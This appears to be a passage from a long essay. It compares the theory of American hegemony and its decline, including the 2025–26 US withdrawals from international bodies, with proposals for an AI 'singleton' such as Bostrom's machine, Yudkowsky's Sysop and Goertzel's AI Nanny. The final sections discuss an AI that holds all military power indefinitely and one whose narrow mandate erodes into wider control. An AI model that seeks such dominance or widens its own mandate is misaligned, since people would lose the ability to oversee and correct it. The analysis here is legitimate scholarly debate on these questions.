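| | 1953 | 1970 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of OECD output | 57.7% | 40.4% | 39.8% |
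| US output as a percentage of Japan's | 1,719 | 345 | 278 |
| US output as a percentage of West Germany's | 839 | 487 | 538 |

The American share fell by 17 percentage points in the first 17 years and by less than one point in the next 16. The lead over Japan kept shrinking, but the leads over West Germany and the Soviet Union grew. The Soviet economy was a little over half the size of the American one in both 1970 and 1984. The American share of world trade also recovered, from 25.8 per cent in 1970 to 27.9 per cent in 1986, though this was because the United States was importing so much.

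Webb and Krasner conclude that the record does not show that a dominant power is bound to decline. The early fall is also less alarming than it looks, because Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war in 1953. But the later stability had a weakness, since the United States paid for some of its growth in the 1980s with large budget deficits and foreign loans and became the world's largest debtor.

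The political scientist Bruce Russett had already objected to this way of measuring hegemony in *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony* (1985), which distinguished a state's resources from its control over outcomes. The United States had a smaller share of world output than in 1950, but the world was still much as it had wanted, with an open economy and peace among its allies. Judged by outcomes, its hegemony had declined much less than its share of output. But a favourable outcome does not show who produced it. Western Europe, for example, might have stayed peaceful for reasons unrelated to American power.

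In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987), the British scholar Susan Strange argued that structural power mattered most, meaning the power to shape the conditions in which others act. She found it in security, production, finance and knowledge, and thought the United States still led in all four. An American company's factory in Brazil adds to Brazil's output, but managers in Detroit may decide what it makes, so national output figures miss part of American power. Strange blamed the disorder of the 1970s and 1980s on how the United States used its power, not on any lack of it. If she was right, decisions in Washington were eroding the order, and different decisions could have slowed the erosion.

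Neither side was writing about China, today's main rival to the United States. China is not a member of the OECD, so an updated version of Webb and Krasner's first measure would leave it out. According to International Monetary Fund figures for 2024, the American economy accounts for about 26 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and is about one and a half times the size of China's. Adjusted for China's lower prices, the Chinese economy is about 30 per cent larger than the American one. China also has by far the world's largest manufacturing sector.

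The United States is much further ahead in military spending and finance. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it accounted for 37 per cent of the world's military spending in 2024, about three times China's share. The dollar made up about 57 per cent of governments' reported foreign currency reserves in 2025, down from about 70 per cent in 2000 but still far more than any other currency. Since 2000, the American lead has clearly narrowed in production, but much less in finance and military power.

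### Leaving international bodies in 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. Both withdrawals took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration announced that it would leave UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 2026. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more international bodies and agreements, 31 of them connected with the United Nations. The 66 included the UN's 1992 climate treaty, which the Senate had approved without opposition.

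The cost of membership cannot explain these decisions. The United States had been giving the WHO roughly 640 million dollars a year, about 0.01 per cent of federal spending. On the day Trump ordered the 66 withdrawals, he also called for a military budget of 1.5 trillion dollars for 2027, the largest in the country's history and about 50 per cent more than the year before. A government that could not afford its position in the world would be unlikely to seek such small savings while planning such a large increase in military spending.

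The administration explained its reasons in its National Security Strategy of late 2025, where it declared an end to the days of the United States "propping up the entire world order like Atlas". It wanted allies to take the main responsibility for their own regions and gave priority to the Western Hemisphere, but it also wanted the United States to have the world's strongest economy and most powerful military. Under this plan, the United States would keep the resources of a hegemon while supplying fewer of the functions. The tariffs and the pressure on NATO allies are consistent with that plan.

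There is some evidence of fiscal strain. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US government spent more on interest than on defence. The 2025 National Security Strategy also criticised earlier leaders for overestimating the country's ability to pay for both a large welfare state and a large foreign-policy apparatus, which is close to Gilpin's conflict between consumption and protection. Yet in July 2025, when Congress could have reduced the strain by raising taxes, it passed a law, mostly of tax cuts, that the Congressional Budget Office expected to add about 3.4 trillion dollars to deficits over ten years.

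The withdrawals therefore look mainly like a loss of will. They also fit Cooley and Nexon's point about movements inside the leading country, because many of Trump's supporters see these institutions as a threat to American sovereignty. A later president could reverse some of the withdrawals. The United States left the Paris agreement in 2020 and rejoined it within months. It has also left UNESCO twice before and returned both times.

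Other countries can adjust before the United States reverses its policy again. In May 2025 China promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years. That replaces less than a sixth of what the United States had been giving, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. So far, the American withdrawal has left the organisation smaller and somewhat more dependent on China. If the United States returns, other members may be less willing to rely on its money, and it may have to pay more for the influence it used to have.

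## Can an order outlast the power that built it?

The United States helped found many of the bodies it is now leaving, and the other members must decide whether to continue without it. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) argued that governments often keep a regime going after the hegemon behind it has weakened, because a regime is easier to maintain than to create. He accepted that American power had done a lot to create the postwar rules on trade and money, but denied that the rules needed the same power to survive.

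He starts from the same assumptions as the scholars he disagreed with, that governments are rational and selfish and that no higher authority enforces their promises.

### Why governments miss good bargains

Governments cooperate, in Keohane's sense, when they settle a conflict by adjusting their policies. If every country's policies already suited the others, nobody would need to cooperate. Governments often fail to reach a deal even when it would help everyone.

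He explains this with the example of a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. The laundry could buy equipment to dry its washing indoors for $20,000, which is less than the damage the soot does, but the factory could eliminate the soot for $10,000.

Stopping the soot at the factory is therefore 10,000 dollars cheaper. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that the two owners would agree on this solution even if no law made the factory pay, because the laundry could offer the factory, say, 15,000 dollars to do it.

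The deal saves the two owners a total of 10,000 dollars, so it falls through if negotiating it and checking the chimney cost more than that. Governments face a worse version of this problem because no court settles who is liable, and each side may hide information from the other.

A regime makes such deals easier to reach. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) could agree on basic principles once instead of for every product. They had a place to meet and a staff to help them, and a country could give way on wheat in return for a concession on steel. The agreement also made some deals riskier, because a private arrangement to favour one trading partner breached GATT and could affect a country's dealings on many other goods.

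Keohane thought the information that regimes provide mattered even more. Buyers pay less for a used car when they can't tell whether it is defective, so owners of good cars may not sell. Similarly, a government offers less in return for a promise when it can't tell whether its partner will keep it. A regime's common rules give governments a standard for judging a partner's record.

### When does cooperation hold?

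Suppose two countries decide each year whether to keep their markets open to each other. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Keohane uses, each gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one country closes its market, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In a single year, each does better by closing its market, whatever the other does, so both close and get 2.

The result can change if they expect to meet again. Suppose that each year there is a chance p that the relationship will last another year, and that once either country closes its market, neither ever opens again. Closing then brings an extra 1 this year and costs 1 in every later year. Staying open is at least as good when

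3/(1 − p) ≥ 4 + 2p/(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. If the chance is three in four, staying open brings 12 in total on average and closing brings 10. If the chance is one in four, staying open brings 4 and closing brings about 4.7, so both countries close.

This assumes that each country notices at once when the other cheats. With a three-in-four chance of continuing, a country whose hidden trade barrier goes unnoticed for three years gets 4 a year during that time. Its average total is about 12.6, so cheating is worthwhile. If its partner notices within two years, it isn't. An institution that reports on members' trade policies can therefore help keep markets open without punishing anyone itself.

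The two countries in this example can be the same size, but cooperation depends on a few countries watching each other closely, much as in Snidal's small groups.

Whether cooperation lasts also depends on what governments care about. If each cared only about being ahead of the other, cooperation and mutual closure would both be worth 0 to each country. Closing first would be worth 3, and a country that did it would have no future gains to lose. This is the most extreme form of the security version's objection. Keohane made his claim mainly about rich market economies, most of which were American allies and had less reason to fear each other's gains.

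Punishment is also difficult, because it hurts the country that carries it out. By 1984 members of GATT had used GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, without success. Keohane relied more on reputation. A government under pressure to restrict imports of nuts and bolts may refuse because it wants other countries to buy its semiconductors, and they will be less willing to make deals with a country that breaks its word.

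### Why a regime is easier to keep than to found

Suppose an international agency costs 100 to set up and 5 a year to run, and brings its members 12 a year. If the founder's decline cuts the benefit to 8, the members still gain 3 a year by keeping the agency, though they would be unlikely to pay 100 to set up a new one for so small a gain. A better-designed agency might bring them 10 a year, but they would have to pay the 100 again to replace the old one.

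Keohane also borrowed a model of cooperation among large firms from the economist Oliver Williamson. In this model, firms that already communicate and trust each other can keep cooperating in conditions too poor for cooperation to begin. By the same reasoning, Keohane expected a long delay between the decline of American power and any breakdown of the postwar rules.

Krasner had also noticed that policy changes late, but had treated the delay as something his theory needed to explain. Keohane's account explains the delay but does not predict how long it should last, so a regime's survival for ten or twenty years does not show whether it will survive permanently.

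A regime's survival also doesn't show that it is good for the world. Keohane points out that governments can use regimes to exploit outsiders, as producers of raw materials do when they form a cartel. Weak countries may also join because a strong one has left them with worse alternatives. The United States, for example, made Britain more dependent on it during and after the Second World War, partly by controlling the level of British reserves.

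### Oil after American dominance

In the 1980 essay that named the theory, Keohane examined whether the regimes for oil, money and trade in manufactured goods had weakened along with American power in each field between 1967 and 1977. The rules had weakened in all three. The theory explained this best in oil, where the United States had lost the most important resource, and least well in trade, where American power had fallen less and new protectionism was due in large part to pressure from domestic industries. Money was between the two.

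The contrast in oil is clearest between 1956 and 1973. In the autumn of 1956, Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Egypt blocked the canal, and Syrian soldiers damaged a pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean, so Western Europe needed oil from elsewhere. American wells had ample spare capacity, and the United States helped to organise emergency shipments. By holding back this help until Britain and France had agreed to withdraw from Egypt, it used its spare oil to discipline its allies as well as to supply them.

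By 1973 the United States no longer had this spare oil. When Arab exporters cut supplies that autumn, several governments tried to make their own deals with the exporters. The international oil companies did more than any government to share the shortage among importing countries, by redirecting tankers.

The United States then led other oil-importing countries in founding the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974. Members promised to hold emergency stocks and, in a serious shortage, to share oil by a formula agreed in advance. Keohane treats the IEA as a regime that governments created without a hegemon, helped by a severe crisis. It is an imperfect example because the United States, though no longer dominant in oil, was still the strongest member and pushed hardest for the agency.

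The IEA did badly when the Iranian Revolution tested it in 1979. The loss of supply was too small to trigger the sharing system, but buyers rushed to stockpile oil. Alm (1981) reports that prices rose by 120 per cent in a year, and doubts that the sharing system would work because so many governments had arranged private supplies. Clark reports that the panic pushed oil to 40 dollars a barrel.

When Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, the IEA urged members to use their stocks and stay out of the bidding. This time the panic was milder. The agency may have helped, but Clark points out that high prices had already reduced demand and encouraged people to use other fuels. By 1981 the market had a surplus of oil.

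The IEA has since become more useful. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its members agreed to release about 180 million barrels from their stocks in two rounds, and the United States supplied about half. Because one member contributed so much, the effort was closer to Olson's privileged group than to cooperation among equals.

### Does a crisis need someone in charge?

Kindleberger (1986) replied to Keohane in *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation* that habits of cooperation may be enough in quiet times, but that somebody has to take charge in a crisis. The repeated game helps to show why. With a three-in-four chance that the game would continue, staying open was worth 12 and closing was worth 10. If a panic raises the immediate gain from closing from 4 to 7, closing is worth 13, and the same two countries stop cooperating even though the same institution is still monitoring them.

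The financial crisis of 2008 looks like a good test. World trade fell by about 12 per cent in 2009, but it recovered most of that loss the next year, and no wave of protectionism like that of the 1930s followed. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that international institutions deserve much of the credit. Leaders of the Group of 20 (G20), which includes China, India and Brazil as well as the rich countries, met in November 2008 and promised not to raise new trade barriers. Many broke the promise, though the new barriers affected only a small share of trade. In April 2009 the leaders agreed to treble the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to 750 billion dollars. The IMF lent to Iceland, which the Federal Reserve had turned down.

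However, the United States was still leading in 2008. It hosted the first of these summits, and the Federal Reserve's swap lines supplied the dollars that foreign banks needed most urgently. Another political scientist, Eric Helleiner, argued in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) that the Federal Reserve had done more than the G20 to contain the panic. Drezner also counted continuing American power among the reasons for the recovery. The crisis therefore shows institutions working alongside a hegemon, but it is little evidence of how they would have worked without one.

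The euro crisis that followed is a better test, because the United States had no direct control over it. Governments in the euro area argued for more than two years over who should pay for rescuing Greece and other countries. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The bank soon announced that it could buy the bonds of countries in trouble. Borrowing costs fell, although the bank never bought any bonds under that programme.

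This supports Kindleberger's view that someone has to be in charge. But the rescuer did not have to be a dominant state, because it was an institution that could create euros. Germany's consent still mattered a great deal, and the euro area has common laws and courts that the wider world lacks.

### Power and purpose

In *International regimes, transactions, and change*, Ruggie (1982) thought both sides had paid too little attention to an order's purpose. A hegemon's power may explain why strong rules exist, but not what they contain. The Dutch dominated the world economy in the seventeenth century without favouring free trade. If Germany had won the Second World War, its economic order would have looked nothing like Bretton Woods.

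Ruggie called the postwar arrangement "embedded liberalism". Governments wanted more open trade than in the 1930s, but they also wanted to protect jobs and incomes at home, which the gold standard had made difficult. Because the leading countries shared this purpose, he argued, the rules could adapt when American power weakened.

| | Leading countries share a purpose | They do not |
|---|---|---|
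| One country dominates | Bretton Woods | Dutch dominance in the seventeenth century |
| No country dominates | After 1971, roughly | Between the world wars |

On this view, governments still wanted an open economy that allowed them to manage employment at home, and the end of fixed exchange rates changed only how they pursued it.

Ruggie reports the economist Peter Kenen's view that power mattered more in some fields than in others. Kenen thought the monetary rules would have been much the same without a hegemon, because they rested on wide agreement, but that the rule against discrimination in trade needed American "muscle". Even with that muscle, the United States could not get rid of about 70 per cent of Britain's imperial preferences in 1947.

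The later record complicates this, because fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s while the trade rules lasted much longer, even though they had needed more pressure at the start. Ruggie can answer that the purpose of the monetary rules survived. But if that purpose is broad enough to fit both fixed and floating rates, the claim that it survived is hard to test, since almost any change short of collapse could count as adaptation.

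The shared purpose was also limited to a fairly small group of countries. Colgan (2021), in *Partial Hegemony*, notes that the postwar order did not extend far beyond the North Atlantic until about 1990. Countries that joined later may value market access without caring much about the bargain behind it.

### Carrying on without the United States

Keohane's book is about an order whose founder has weakened. In 2025 and 2026 the United States is still very strong but has turned against many of its own rules, which puts it closer to the Dutch case in Ruggie's table. Other countries now have to replace what it supplied and also cope with its opposition.

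The clearest substitute for a dominant power is in trade law. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over from GATT in 1995, has an Appellate Body set up to hear appeals in trade disputes. American governments complained that it exceeded its powers, and they blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new cases. A country that loses at the first stage can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the case. Indonesia did this in 2022, after losing a dispute with the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports.

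In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The arbitrators decided their first case in 2022, a dispute between Colombia and the European Union over frozen chips. In July 2025 they ruled largely for the European Union in a dispute with China over patents. Britain had joined the month before, and by then the members accounted for more than half of world trade.

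This fits Keohane's argument well. The members already had the WTO's rules, past rulings and first-stage panels, so they needed to replace only one part. But they have rarely used the arrangement, and it does not bind the United States or India, so it cannot give an exporter a ruling against the American tariffs that do the most damage.

In 2025 Keohane and the political scientist Joseph Nye, his collaborator since the 1970s, published "The End of the Long American Century" in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the Trump administration was using other countries' dependence on the United States to coerce them, and was weakening the ties and goodwill that gave the United States this power. Keohane had asked in 1984 what would happen after American power declined, and he and Nye now warned that the United States could cause that decline itself.

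Other countries have found it easier to replace American money than American capacity. When the United States cut its aid to Ukraine in 2025, European governments gave more. They also began paying for American weapons through a NATO scheme, because European factories could not supply enough air defence missiles. No European country has yet replaced the American nuclear guarantee.

Crisis lending in dollars is even harder to replace. China, Japan, South Korea and the countries of South-East Asia can borrow up to 240 billion dollars from a joint fund, the Chiang Mai Initiative. In 2008 South Korea drew on a swap line from the Federal Reserve instead of the fund's smaller predecessor, which would have required an IMF programme for most of the money. The fund can lend only dollars its members already hold, and it has not yet had to stop a large panic.

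Nobody has taken over the job of buying surplus goods in a slump either. China exported over a trillion dollars more in goods than it imported in 2025, so it adds to the surplus. The European Union's market is large enough to help, but in October 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting the EU's tariff-free steel quotas by nearly half and doubling the duty on imports above them to 50 per cent, partly because it feared that steel shut out of the United States would come to Europe.

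## Which of these functions would a minimal singleton have to perform?

Proposals for a limited singleton concern force and dangerous technology, and they overlap with a hegemon's functions mainly in rules and security. They do not include lending in a panic or buying surplus goods in a slump.

### Three proposals

Bostrom gives a singleton no fixed list of tasks, but he names four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. The first two are arms races and a race to colonise space that would burn up resources everyone could have shared. He also fears that one group might use a decisive technological lead to harm or rob the rest of humanity, and that evolution might push future beings in directions nobody would want. A singleton might prevent the last of these by changing which kinds of beings reproduce most successfully. The almost undetectable machine in his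 example, which guarantees security and does little else, could hardly deal with all four problems without becoming much more intrusive.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a superintelligent machine called a Sysop, short for "system operator", that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could do what they liked with their own property unless they tried to hurt someone. If a man tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the command would fail.

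Yudkowsky starts from a future with many independent communities, each run by its own superintelligence. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor can destroy the rest, and with enough communities an aggressor will eventually turn up. If each community has a 2 per cent chance of being an aggressor, a hundred communities have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If defence is easier, a community whose rulers torture its inhabitants can keep out any rescuer. A Sysop underneath all the communities would prevent both, but it would have to stop wars between communities and also watch how people treat each other inside every one.

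The Sysop would also keep track of property. Yudkowsky imagined giving each of the world's six billion people an equal share of the Solar System. Anyone who created a new person, for instance by copying himself, might have to give that person enough resources to live on. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to choose this arrangement only if his reasons for it turned out to be right, rather than have programmers impose it. He listed claims that, if true, would count against it, including that no single entity can be trusted with power.

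In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine perhaps as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. He worried that technology lets people do more and more damage with less money and skill, while governments react slowly. His AI Nanny would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and it would block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would also help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

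The Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and Goertzel hoped that people would use the time to learn how to build a safe one. A journal version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that would hold back vastly superhuman AI forever.

| | Hegemon | Bostrom's unobtrusive machine | Yudkowsky's Sysop | Goertzel's AI Nanny |
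|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Trade, money, some weapons | A few background conditions | No coercion of anyone | No technology that threatens its work |
| Protection | Chosen allies | General security | Every thinking being | Humanity, mainly from its own technology |
| Monitoring | Partial, often by agreement | Not specified | Everywhere, but unobtrusive | Worldwide surveillance |
| Resources | Loans, aid and investment | Power to tax and allocate territory | Tracks each person's share | Helps to end scarcity |
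| Open market, crisis lending, currency | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Planned end | None | None | None | Within 200 years |

### One task and nothing else

A minimal singleton would have only one task, which is to prevent anyone from building a weapon that could end civilisation. Some of a hegemon's functions would be part of that task. Others might be worth performing only because people would resist or evade the ban more without them. The singleton would not need the rest. The sorting below is original analysis and rests on argument alone.

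| Function | Does the singleton have to perform it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Yes, within the mandate | Someone has to define a forbidden weapon |
| Enforcement | Yes | A single failure could be fatal |
| Security for others | Perhaps, to get compliance | States that give up weapons may fear their neighbours |
| Market access | No | Tariffs do not build weapons |
| Long-term capital | No | It is useful only as a reward for complying |
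| Currency and exchange rates | No | The singleton can enforce its ban without financial sanctions |
| Policy coordination | No | Interest rates have no direct bearing on the ban |
| Cash in a crisis | Rarely | A collapsing state may lose control of dangerous material |

### Rules and enforcement

The singleton first needs to define the weapons it forbids. Twenty nuclear warheads probably could not end civilisation, but a state that has made twenty knows how to make two thousand. A laboratory studying how influenza spreads may use the same equipment as one designing a pandemic virus. The singleton would have to intervene before anyone finished a weapon, and the earlier it intervened, the more harmless work it would have to control.

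If the singleton is a machine, its designers must also build this definition into it. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most or all of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. A short mandate does not remove the difficulty, because the machine must still understand "do nothing else" as its designers meant it. Goertzel admits that he has no perfect solution. He would instruct his Nanny to stay open to people's suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, but he concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

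Enforcement would have to be far more reliable than any hegemon's has been. Britain's patrols did some good even though most slave ships got past them, but civilisation might not survive a single failure to stop someone building a weapon capable of ending it. If ten groups a year tried and the singleton stopped 99 per cent of them, one would succeed about every ten years. To reduce that to one every thousand years, it would have to stop 99.99 per cent.

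False alarms make this harder. If one of 10,000 laboratories with the right equipment were making a weapon, a monitoring system that catches 99 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones would probably find it, along with about a hundred innocent laboratories. To be safe, the singleton would then have to search them all or shut them down.

American officials faced a similar problem in 1946, when they looked for a way to prevent a nuclear arms race. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which advisers wrote for the State Department, concluded that inspectors could not police a ban while each country ran its own uranium and plutonium plants. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. The advisers thought that even an authority with this narrow purpose had to take over much of an industry. Bernard Baruch presented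 a revised plan to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed.

The singleton would also have to stop anyone from becoming strong enough to overthrow it, because a successful challenger could then build the weapon. Amadori and colleagues describe how the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could stop every other AI programme by attacking or threatening to attack. An AI system that could defeat the singleton might also be very good at designing medicines, so preventing such systems could deprive people of valuable treatments. A space colony beyond the singleton's reach would pose the same danger, so the singleton would have to follow the colonists or keep them at home.

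Even so, this singleton would tolerate much that the Sysop would prevent. A government could torture its prisoners or invade a neighbour with tanks, and the singleton would not intervene unless somebody began to build a forbidden weapon.

### Protection for states that disarm

The mandate might still give the singleton an indirect reason to stop an invasion. A small nuclear-armed country might border a large one with an army ten times the size. If the singleton takes away both countries' nuclear weapons, the small one becomes much easier to invade and has a strong reason to hide a few warheads.

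Let q be the chance that the singleton finds a hidden weapon in time, V the weapon's value to a government that gets away with hiding it, and P the penalty for a government that does not. Hiding the weapon pays if

(1 − q)V > qP, which means q < V/(V + P).

With a penalty of 40, a country that feels safe and values the weapon at 10 will not hide it if the chance of detection is above one in five. A country that fears invasion may value the weapon at 160, and the chance of detection would then have to be above four in five to deter it. A guarantee against invasion would reduce the weapon's value to that country, so weaker monitoring would be enough.

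A singleton that detected 99.99 per cent of attempts would deter almost every government, even if it protected none of them. Protection would let it achieve the same safety record with a lower success rate. If security guarantees cut the number of attempts from ten a year to one, the singleton could limit successful attempts to one in a thousand years by stopping 99.9 per cent of them instead of 99.99 per cent. Guarantees would not reduce attempts by groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Protection is therefore useful for enforcing the ban among states, but a singleton with good enough monitoring could do without it.

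Most countries would not need compensation for the ban, since they have no such weapons to give up and would gain when their neighbours disarmed. Demand for protection would come mainly from weaker nuclear-armed states and from countries, such as Japan and South Korea, that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons.

Providing that protection would greatly enlarge the singleton's role. It would have to decide where each country's borders run and who attacked first. In Kashmir, for example, India and Pakistan each claim land that the other holds, and both would lose their nuclear weapons under the ban. The singleton could protect whatever each side holds when the guarantee begins, but that would settle the dispute for as long as the guarantee lasted. A minimal singleton that offered protection would probably have to allocate territory, even if its mandate never mentioned borders.

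### Trade, loans and money

A minimal singleton would not have to keep markets open, because a country can refrain from building a doomsday weapon whether or not it can sell its steel abroad. The singleton might even have to restrict trade, since it would want to know who was buying uranium or machines that assemble DNA.

One objection is that economic disorder can lead to war, and a government at war has more reason to want a terrible weapon. The Depression helped bring Hitler to power, so performing Kindleberger's functions might have prevented his rise as well as the slump. But by the same reasoning, a singleton would have to manage inflation, unemployment and almost anything else that can make a country more aggressive, and it would no longer be minimal. It could instead wait to intervene until someone began to build the weapon, and the better its monitoring was, the less it would need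 to know about the economy.

The dollar's role as a reserve currency has helped the United States enforce rules. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly 9 billion dollars for handling dollar payments that broke American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Foreign banks obey such sanctions because they cannot do without access to dollars. A singleton that could enter a factory and disable the equipment would not need financial pressure of this kind.

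A weaker singleton might still offer rewards. Amadori and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that the United States offer its rivals a deal once it is clearly winning the AI race. The rivals would accept limits on dangerous technology, and the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Market access and investment are among many other possible rewards, but the singleton would not have to keep a market open to the whole world or lend more in bad years.

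A minimal singleton would still need some income of its own. A hegemon pays for its functions mostly out of its own economy, which is why Olson's question of who gains enough to pay matters so much. A singleton would have no free riders if it taxed everyone, and a machine singleton with its own power stations and factories might not need taxes.

The world would still need the functions dropped from the mandate. Banks would still panic under this singleton, and the Federal Reserve or some other institution would still have to lend to them.

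### Crises

A financial crisis can give the singleton a reason to act if it leaves a government unable to pay the people who guard its weapons. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Congress created the Nunn–Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The United States also helped fund a centre in Moscow that gave unemployed weapons scientists civilian research so that they would not sell their skills. A singleton might spend money in a similar way, but it could also remove the dangerous material itself, which would solve the problem without rescuing the government or its banks.

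What a singleton must do after its enforcement fails depends on the wording of its mandate. Suppose a laboratory secretly makes a deadly virus and the virus escapes. A singleton ordered only to prevent people from building such weapons has failed and has nothing left to do. If it were instead ordered to block threats that could end civilisation, it would have to help contain the virus, and it might need stocks of vaccines, the power to close borders and perhaps hospitals. The second mandate seems more sensible, but it allows the singleton to do far more.

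The broader mandate would also create a moral hazard like the one lenders of last resort face, because a laboratory may take less care if it expects the singleton to contain any accident. But the singleton would already be supervising those it might have to rescue, unlike the Federal Reserve in 2008.

A singleton restricted to preventing the end of civilisation would face more pressure to exceed its mandate during a lesser disaster. Covid-19 killed millions of people but did not threaten civilisation. A singleton with the surveillance and equipment to stop it would have been forbidden to use them for that purpose, though many people would have wanted it to act.

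### Is a minimal state the better model?

A hegemon supplies loans, markets and protection partly because it needs other states to accept its rules, buy its exports and repay its banks. A singleton that could stop any weapons programme by force might need none of these things. If so, it would not need to perform most of a hegemon's functions, and the history of hegemons may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

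A state that provides little more than police, courts and an army may be a closer model for a minimal singleton than a hegemon is. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. Neither Britain nor the United States had such a monopoly over the countries it led. Goertzel compares the AI Nanny to government because he finds both rather offensive but thinks human nature makes them necessary.

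The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. People without a government would pay agencies to protect them, and one agency would come to dominate each area. That agency would forbid outsiders to punish its customers by methods it considered unreliable. Since this would leave the outsiders less able to defend their rights, the agency would owe them compensation, and the cheapest form would usually be to protect them too. It would then protect everyone in the area, much as a state does.

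Nozick's argument leads to almost the same list of functions as the weapons ban. Enforcement comes first, protection follows when people lose the means to defend themselves, and trade and lending stay in private hands. But Nozick thought the agency owed people protection as a matter of justice. A singleton that pursued only its mandate would protect the small country only if that made cheating less likely, and with nearly perfect monitoring it could let the country be invaded. If its designers thought this was unfair, they would have to write protection into the mandate.

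The two models also differ in whom they control. Under the first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but could not tax or punish individuals. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 15 (1787) that such a government could enforce its laws only by going to war with its own members. A court can punish one person without attacking the state where he lives.

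A singleton that ordered governments to close their weapons laboratories, and punished those that refused, would face the same problem as the old Congress and would resemble the United States confronting North Korea. If it could enter a laboratory and switch off the equipment itself, it would be much more like a police force. The history of hegemons is therefore most relevant to a singleton that has to work through governments.

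### What would it still need from others?

Even a police force depends on people who report crimes and accept its authority. In the laboratory example, the monitoring system flagged about a hundred innocent laboratories along with the guilty one. If on-site safety officers could clear 95 per cent of the innocent ones without missing the guilty one, the singleton would have about six left to search. If the staff saw the singleton as an enemy, they might mislead it or refuse to help, and it would have to search all the flagged laboratories.

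A minimal singleton would also have to obtain the machinery it works through. The AI Nanny would watch and act partly through building controls, self-driving cars and robot factories. People would own most of these at first and could disconnect them. Bostrom notes that wider use of encryption could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. Goertzel accepts that setting up the Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would have to install it without asking the others, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now.

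Legitimacy matters more directly to the AI Nanny, because it is inhibited from acts that a strong majority would oppose. If most people came to hate the searches, the Nanny would have to choose between obeying them and stopping dangerous technology. The singleton in the weapons example has no such inhibition, but public hostility would still make its work harder, because people who resented the searches would hide more from it, including harmless things.

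How well this reply defends the comparison with hegemons depends on who or what the singleton is. A government that controlled a very capable AI, as in the dominance doctrine, would still need engineers, officials and soldiers willing to carry out its orders. A machine with its own sensors, factories and robots would need far less from anyone. It might depend on people's cooperation only while they were still building its equipment and could refuse to finish it.

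## Would a dominant AI with a narrow mandate erode as hegemons have?

A dominant AI might lose its position, or it might keep its position while the limits on its mandate erode. In the earlier example, the AI only enforces a ban on civilisation-ending weapons. It would lose its position if a rival destroyed it after fifty years. Its mandate would have eroded if it still controlled every army by then but had started to approve new medicines and set speed limits. A power can overstep its limits while its position is secure, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

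### The argument that it would last

*Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 forum post that describes itself as speculative, describes two ways AI could end great-power competition. One country might use AI to outgrow the others, or rivals might let their AI systems negotiate a settlement in which everyone gives up their weapons and an AI enforces the terms. In both cases, a singleton would hold all military power. Unlike every earlier hegemon, it "does not die and faces no external rivals", so the post concludes that it could stay in control indefinitely.

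*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years. AGI is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and the successors want something else. Software does not age as people do, and people or machines can compare copies of it to find errors.

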